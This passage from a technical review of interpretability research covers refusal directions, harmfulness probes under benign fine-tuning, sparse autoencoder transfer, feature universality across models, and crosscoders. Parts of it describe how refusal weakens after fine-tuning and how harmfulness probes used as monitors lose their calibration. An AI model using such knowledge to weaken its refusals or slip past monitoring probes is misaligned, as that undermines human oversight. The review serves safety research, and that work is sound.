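A simplified example shows how the first can work while the second fails. Let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with $u$ standing for "this request is harmful" and $w$ for "start refusing". In the base model, harmful requests have a value of 10 along $u$, harmless ones have 0, and neither has anything along $w$. The base model's difference of means therefore points along $u$. In the chat model, earlier layers have learned to turn harmfulness into refusal, so its direction is mostly $w$:

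$$r = 0.28\,u + 0.96\,w$$

In the base model, harmful requests score $10 \times 0.28 = 2.8$ along $r$ and harmless ones score 0, so $r$ separates them perfectly. But if later layers of the chat model respond only to $w$, adding $u$ at this point has no effect, because the step that would have turned $u$ into $w$ has already happened. The two models' directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.28, which is enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but not to change the chat model's behavior by adding $u$.

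The base version of Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the direction found in it probably reflects harmfulness more than refusal. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the chat model's refusal direction changed the behaviour of base models. If so, refusal directions transfer better from chat to base than from base to chat, the opposite of representations of facts.

### Different training methods, different refusal directions

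Even models fine-tuned from the same base model can end up with different refusal directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary SFT; reasoning-augmented SFT, which adds written reasoning about whether a request is safe; and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

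In all three families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's direction and from the other methods' directions. The SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than to the reasoning method's. In the later layers of Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but ORPO needs pairs of answers and used a different set of 11,179 prompts. That makes the similarity between SFT and ORPO more striking, since they shared less data than the two kinds of SFT did. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen begin by writing out their reasoning, so they aren't yet about to refuse at the end of the prompt. But the reasoning version of Llama often answers harmful requests directly, and its direction also differed.

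They also used patching to find the component with the largest effect on refusal in each model:

| Base model | Layers | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | head 25, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

The fine-tuning method hardly affects the approximate depth, but it sometimes affects which component matters. In Llama, head 25 works against refusal in all three fine-tuned versions, but the strength of its effect differs (−0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented SFT and −0.15 after ORPO).

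Some of the differences may be noise. When the team resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma changed a lot for SFT and ORPO, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 with the original ranking. They also compared only one trained model per method and family, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering Gemma towards refusal worked better at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest than at the later layers where patching had the most effect. Causal tracing is likewise an unreliable guide to where to edit a fact. In the reasoning model, steering at the earlier layers cut the jailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%, while steering at the later ones cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The earlier layers were 22–26 in this model but 27–31 in its SFT sibling, so a safety team could not simply copy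 the layer numbers from one to the other.

### Harmfulness probes on 138 fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data. This can weaken refusal even if the data are harmless, just as fine-tuning an image generator can bring back erased concepts. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. We can't tell which from the refusal rate alone, because it is the same in both cases.

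Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used frozen probes to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets: three of general instructions or coding tasks, one of school maths problems and one of medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while 18 runs changed all the weights. With three random seeds for each combination, this produced 138 fine-tuned models.

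They trained linear probes on each original chat model to separate harmful from harmless requests, at every layer and at two token positions. One was the last token of the request, where the model has processed the whole request. The other was the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. They then applied the frozen probes to the fine-tuned models. The test set had 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests that were not used to train the probes.

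They measured separation in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the ranking, and so can't show how far apart the two groups are. For that they used

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

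$$\text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A retention of 1 means the old probe separates the groups as well as before. The reported value for each model is the median retention over the layers between 50% and 95% of its depth.

Two language models judged whether each answer complied with the harmful request. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The results at the two positions were very different:

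| Measure | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Lowest AUROC in any model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusal weakened | at most 3% | median 39% |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

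After fine-tuning, a probe at the last token of the request still separated harmful from harmless requests, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The same kind of probe at the last token of the template missed many harmful requests because its old threshold no longer worked. Its ranking was still nearly perfect, so a new threshold would separate the two groups again. The choice of token therefore matters for anyone who deploys such a probe as a monitor.

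The loss at the template has two parts. Where refusal weakened, the distance between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests fell to about 0.53 of its original size, because the harmful scores moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The scores also became 1.30 times as spread out. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38.

The requests that moved furthest were mostly those that a fine-tuned model answered. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median of 0.39 at the template, and those it refused had a median of 0.62. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95. The original model's scores at the template hardly predicted which requests a fine-tuned model would answer, so most of these were not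 borderline cases before fine-tuning.

The template probe changed early in training. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its final 22 points. Retention might therefore serve as an early warning, but only for comparing fine-tunes of the same model. In some versions of Gemma-3-12B, retention was 0.42–0.50 after harmful compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while in Qwen3-32B it was 0.57–0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

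### How general is the result?

To check whether fine-tuning changes the template token in general, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell whether a request is long, a property unrelated to harm. This probe's retention at the template token fell to 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. So fine-tuning disturbs many kinds of information at this token, but the harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely.

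In the fine-tuned models where refusal had weakened, refitting the harmfulness probe on each model raised its median retention at the template from 0.38 to 0.67. Part of the loss therefore came from a change in direction, which a new probe can follow, but the models also lost some separation that a new linear probe can't recover.

The near-perfect results at the request depend partly on the test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could learn differences in style as well as in harmfulness. Matching the requests for length did not change the results, but using requests from other sources lowered them. On these requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.83–0.96 in the original models. Where refusal weakened, its median retention was 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template.

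The original threshold also transferred poorly to requests from new sources. The original models' probes at the end of the request caught only 27–51% of the harmful ones. Their probes at the end of the template caught 97–99%, but also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The end-of-request probe seems to measure something closer to whether the request is harmful, and the end-of-template probe something closer to whether the model is inclined to refuse it. A safety team that relies only on the end-of-request probe could keep using it after fine-tuning, but would need to recalibrate it for new kinds of requests.

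Some of the apparent difference between truthfulness and refusal may come from the token positions at which they were measured. Du and colleagues measured truthfulness at the end of a statement, but chose the position for refusal by how well the direction worked, which led them to a position in the template. Cao and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction at the end of the request kept all of its separation (median 1.01), while the refusal direction at the end of the template kept only 0.43 where refusal weakened. Reports of a concept's location should therefore specify the token position as well as the layer.

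Probes find only correlations, so the change at the template could cause the weaker refusal or merely accompany it. The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning in English, so it does not show how reinforcement learning affects either probe.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders on chat models

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse a base model's SAE on the chat version. A test on Gemma 2 9B used 1,024 answers written by the chat model. At chosen layers, researchers replaced the chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Its predictions worsened little with SAEs trained on the chat model, and only slightly more with SAEs trained on the base model.

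The base SAEs did less well on another measure, failing to reconstruct a noticeably larger share of the activations' variance than the chat SAEs. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the average next token. This would be a problem for safety research, because a feature that matters only in the first words of a refusal would barely affect an average over whole answers.

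SAEs trained on a base model can still pick up features involved in refusal in its chat version. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied such SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found the refusal direction in each chat model and selected the latents closest to it. They then ranked these latents by their effect on the first word of the answer, using a gradient-based estimate of patching, and tested the top ones by changing their activations.

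The latents formed two groups, one for harmful content and one for refusal. Turning down the harm latents suppressed the refusal latents at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for randomly chosen latents. This is causal evidence for the separation between harmfulness and refusal that the frozen probes suggest. The results also show that dictionaries from base models contain useful features for studying refusal in chat models, though chat models may have others that these dictionaries lack.

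### Reusing them on compressed models

Compression also changes a model's weights without giving it new coordinates. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The pruning method gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

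where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\|X_j\|_2$ measures how strong its input typically is, and it removes the weights with the lowest scores. They then compared the original model's SAE with one trained from scratch on the pruned model.

The original SAE worked about as well as the new one. At layer 12 of Gemma, it scored slightly higher (0.852 against 0.824) on one measure of how well the model's predictions survive reconstruction, where 1 is perfect. Gupte and colleagues also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights lowered the score to 0.821, and removing half lowered it to 0.775. In GPT-2 Small, removing up to 90% of the SAE's weights only slightly increased reconstruction error for MLP outputs and the residual stream, but attention outputs were more sensitive.

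These experiments cover pruning but not quantization, which stores weights less precisely. They evaluate the SAE mainly by reconstruction and general tests of its latents. A team that relies on a particular latent, such as one for harmful content, would still have to check that the latent responds to the same texts after pruning.

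## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

An SAE trained on a base model also works on the model's chat version because the chat version started from the base model's weights. Separately trained models don't share starting weights, so if their features match, each model must have learned them independently. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features.

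In *Convergent Learning*, an early test, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random seeds. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated most with its own. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the networks shared some features but not others. Groups of units in different networks also covered the same subspaces of activation space, but the individual units represented different directions within them.

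*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made universality one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks and extended it from features to circuits. Its examples included curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. The researchers had found these in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

Two models could be "the same" in at least four ways:

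- Same neurons: a neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other that is active on the same inputs, though its number may differ.
- Same features: the counterparts are directions, such as SAE latents, and not necessarily single neurons.
- Same overall geometry: both models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
- Same algorithm: both models solve a task in the same steps.

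Models can match in one of these ways but not another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to work out which rotation results from two others. All the networks used variants of the same algorithm, but those with the same architecture could learn different sets of representations, or learn the same ones in a different order.

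### Few neurons have a counterpart

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons under very favourable conditions. They compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. They then gave each neuron $i$ an excess correlation:

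$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{(m)}\right)$$

The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$. The second is its highest correlation after a random matrix (roughly a rotation) mixes the neurons within each layer of $m$. Mixing preserves most of the layer's information but not its individual neurons. If the neuron's correlation with its best match is no higher among the real neurons than among the mixtures, the match is not evidence about individual neurons.

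Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures would qualify, because the difference is 0.6. Only 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. One explanation they offer is that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but that doesn't explain the gap between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, which are about the same size.

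Many of the universal neurons respond to something simple. The most common kind, found mostly in the first two layers, detects a particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have their own neuron. Others respond to the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as places in Canada.

Populations of neurons were more consistent across models than individual neurons. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, neurons that raise the scores of a group of related tokens became more common after halfway through the layers. Near the end, neurons that lower such scores became much more common. Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. A type of neuron can therefore appear at a similar relative depth in different models even if few neurons of that type have an exact counterpart.

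*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training. On average, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters, so most had emerged before the first checkpoint tested. At least 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

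These shares depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons would count as universal at a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.41% at 0.6. Nandan and colleagues also compared models one pair at a time, which is a looser test than averaging over four models.

Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. If the second group was all the non-universal neurons, as the paper describes it, then the model hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without further checks. Zeroing universal neurons also did by far the most damage in the first layer, where many of them detect words. Removing these may deprive later layers of basic information about the text, so the result doesn't show that universal neurons throughout the model are especially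 important.

### Matching SAE latents

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in another model, even if that model has features for all of them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares SAE latents rather than neurons.

First, they ran the same text through two models and paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in the other's whose activations correlated with it most. This requires models that split text into the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

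Second, they tested whether the paired latents had a similar arrangement in the two models. Each latent has a dictionary vector, but vectors from different models use different coordinates, so the team used two measures that rotation doesn't affect. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions of variation and measures how well a linear transformation aligns them. RSA (representational similarity analysis) computes the distances between all pairs of latents within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. SVCCA is the looser test because it allows stretching as well as rotation.

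The middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA, which compares latents after a linear transformation, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA, which compares the original distances between latents, was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairings. The latents therefore correspond much better after a linear transformation. Early and late layers scored lower, and the first layer never matched significantly.

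Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents for related concepts. The table gives SVCCA scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70M against layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B against layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept group | Pythia: latents | Pythia: matched | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: latents | Gemma: matched | Gemma: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
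| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every match was statistically significant except countries in Gemma (p = 0.07), which was the smallest group. Shuffled scores are higher for smaller groups, because fewer vectors are easier to line up by chance. So the 0.83 for emotions doesn't necessarily mean that emotions match better than time.

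These results apply only to the latents that passed the filters. The others may represent things that only one model has learned, but the SAEs could also be the reason they have no match, since two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different latents. The comparisons were also between models from the same family, so they provide little evidence about whether, for instance, Llama and Gemma learn the same features.

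### Comparing a transformer with Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two less similar models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and training dataset but have different architectures. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they then found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

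The highest of so many correlations will be above zero even by chance, so the researchers compared the result with a random baseline. To estimate how high a realistic score could be, they repeated the search on a Pythia model trained with a different random seed, and on a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

| What the Pythia latents were matched with | Average best correlation |
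|---|---|
| Random latents, equally sparse | below 0.196 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with retrained SAEs | 0.806 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowered the average from 1 to 0.806. Training the model from a new seed lowered it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only 0.044 more. Over 55% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. For over 60%, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Mamba may have had a slight advantage, because its extra layers provided more latents to search. Individual neurons matched much worse, with an average of 0.291.

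The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as single words, word endings or punctuation marks. Latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. A Pythia latent for kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, had a correlation of 0.355 with its best match in Mamba, a latent that responded to words related to books, videos and events. The low score could mean that the models have different concepts, or that they have much the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart, so they couldn't identify any feature that only one architecture had. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

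They also compared how the two models continue a repeated pattern "A B". Transformers do this with previous-token heads and induction heads. Using path patching, they found that Mamba does something similar with its running state in layer 17. A short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it, combines the information about A and B.

However, Mamba writes this information into its state at the token after B, one token late. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it occurs. The algorithm is essentially the same in both architectures, but anyone who patched Mamba's state only at B, where the transformer combines the two tokens, would miss this step.

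### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A broader version of universality concerns the whole geometry of a model's representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and models trained on either should come to represent it.

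They support this with a mathematical argument about an idealized world. Some models learn which observations tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ vectors whose dot product is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that they occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, then images occur together as often as the matching descriptions do. The image model and the text model must then have the same dot products, up to a constant. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and text don't correspond this neatly, since a caption leaves out much of what is in the picture.

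Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. Given a set of images with captions, they find the $k$ images closest to image $i$ in a vision model, and the $k$ captions closest to caption $i$ in a language model:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

If three of the ten nearest images are paired with three of the ten nearest captions, a pair's score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

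Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. On 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, better language models aligned more closely with vision models. But that alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that a test on only 1,024 pairs of images and captions can detect only coarse similarity. In a set that small, the nearest neighbours of a car might be any other vehicles, because there is nothing closer. In a set of millions, a vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while a language model's may be captions about the same make of car. When ten neighbours were compared, the agreement between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million.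 Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, the agreement between images and text stayed stable, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer detail.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. Models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks than those in the original study aligned less closely with vision than the old trend predicted. On two benchmarks of more basic language ability, the trend partly continued.

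In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with the length of a model's vectors, even for unrelated data. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between alignment and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure.

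They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this, finding that alignment across 204 pairs of models approached zero as the required agreement on distances became stricter. Koepke and colleagues accept the result on neighbours but dispute that it shows fine local agreement, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

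The theory is also disputed. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun offered a proof of the hypothesis for JEPAs, models that learn by predicting representations, but *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes the proof.

Most of this criticism concerns images and text. Koepke and colleagues' tests of six language models from different families are more relevant to carrying findings between language models. The models ranked the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But a shared architecture can produce high similarity even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

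### Why the same geometry doesn't mean the same features

Even two models with exactly the same geometry may not have matching features. Suppose that two models have activation vectors of only two numbers, and that model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 45 degrees:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English chat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French chat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| English contract | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
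| French contract | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The distances between texts are the same in both models, so nearest neighbours, RSA and CKA would all show a perfect match. But the first number is 1 for French and 0 for English in model A, while in model B it is 0 for both English chat and French contracts. A frozen probe that uses the first number to detect French would fail in model B.

Model B does have a direction for French, (0.71, 0.71), and a learned rotation would find it, which would be transfer at the fourth level. But we can't tell from the geometry whether model B uses that direction. The four texts form a square, and later layers of model A might respond to its sides (language and type of text), while those of model B respond to its diagonals. Finding out would require an intervention, such as steering along the direction.

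### A shared feature can be at another depth

Of the four versions, the evidence best supports the one about features, at least for simple and common ones. Single neurons rarely match, even between two models that differ only in their random seed. Language models have similar geometry to one another, but image and text models share only its broad outlines. The same algorithm can appear in different architectures, though the evidence for this comes from a few simple tasks.

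Matching features usually appear at a similar relative depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match tended to be in a nearby layer of the other model. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia, which has 12 layers, with Mamba, which has 24, and found that the match for a latent in Pythia's layer $l$ was most often around Mamba's layer $2l$. But the latent for intellectual works was in Pythia's layer 7, and its match was in Mamba's layer 19 instead of 14. Wilam's two code models differed even more, with specialized neurons for largely the same constructs at very different relative depths. A feature found in one model is therefore worth looking for in another, starting at the same relative depth, but the search has to cover the other layers too.

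## Can several models share one dictionary of features?

Many SAE latents have no counterpart in another model's SAE. Wang and colleagues retrained SAEs on the same Pythia model and found that the SAEs themselves cause part of this mismatch. It therefore helps to know how often separately trained SAEs find the same feature in one model before asking whether that feature exists in another.

### One model, two random seeds

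Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which are the dictionary entries. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

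Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same MLP of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. With 131,072 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30%. Adding more seeds increased the overlap slowly. In a set of nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE responded to letters inside longer words. Wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the fraction shared. SAEs that penalise the total size of the entries shared more latents than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries for each token.

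Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the unshared latents contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule were all different.

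Individually, the unstable latents mattered little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even when the team compensated by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one, removing the unstable ones had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. That region was fairly large, with an effective dimension 59–65% that of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents.

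The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had almost no stable latents, yet automatically written descriptions of their latents could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

### Two descriptions of the same plane

A two-dimensional example shows how SAEs can agree on a region but not on the latents within it. Suppose that some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and that two SAEs each have three latents for it:

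| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| SAE B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Each SAE can represent any point in the plane by adding positive multiples of at most two of its vectors. The point (1, 0) is latent 1 alone in SAE A, and latent 1 plus latent 3 in SAE B. The point (0.5, 0.87) is latent 1 plus latent 2 in SAE A, and latent 1 alone in SAE B. But no vector in A has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any vector in B, so the matching rule would find no matches. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, both dictionaries are equally good, and the random seed determines which one training produces.

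Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 concepts almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same thing could be happening in language models, but the team doesn't claim it explains every unstable latent.

When two dictionaries are equally good, more data can't determine which one an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random part of the data will converge on the same latents as one trained on all of it. One condition is that there is a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its entries.

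In practice, more data does help. They compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch:

| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, penalty-based SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
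| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents are reproducible. The percentages may also be higher than independent runs would give. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the seed, and the unstable share in their SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

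### Crosscoders and their preference for shared latents

Training a single dictionary on both models avoids the need to match latents afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose, among others. Models A and B process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ into one list of latent activations:

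$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent $i$ has one activation $f_i$ but two dictionary vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two models' activations. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

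where $\hat{x}^m$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A latent whose two vectors are about equally long is shared. If one vector is close to zero, the latent is exclusive to the other model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, most of which had no obvious meaning. They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The early layers of all three tended to share latents, and so did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model had a largely separate set.

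*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains why the loss favours shared latents. Suppose a latent lowers the error by 10 in each model it serves and adds a penalty of 4 for each. A latent shared by two models then improves the loss by 12, and an exclusive one improves it by 6. If there are more concepts than latents, training will cover the shared concepts first, and each exclusive latent has to represent several concepts to improve the loss as much as a shared one would. In a Claude base model and its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

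*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with BatchTopK. This newer version still favors latents with a vector in both models, because it ranks latents by $f_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$.

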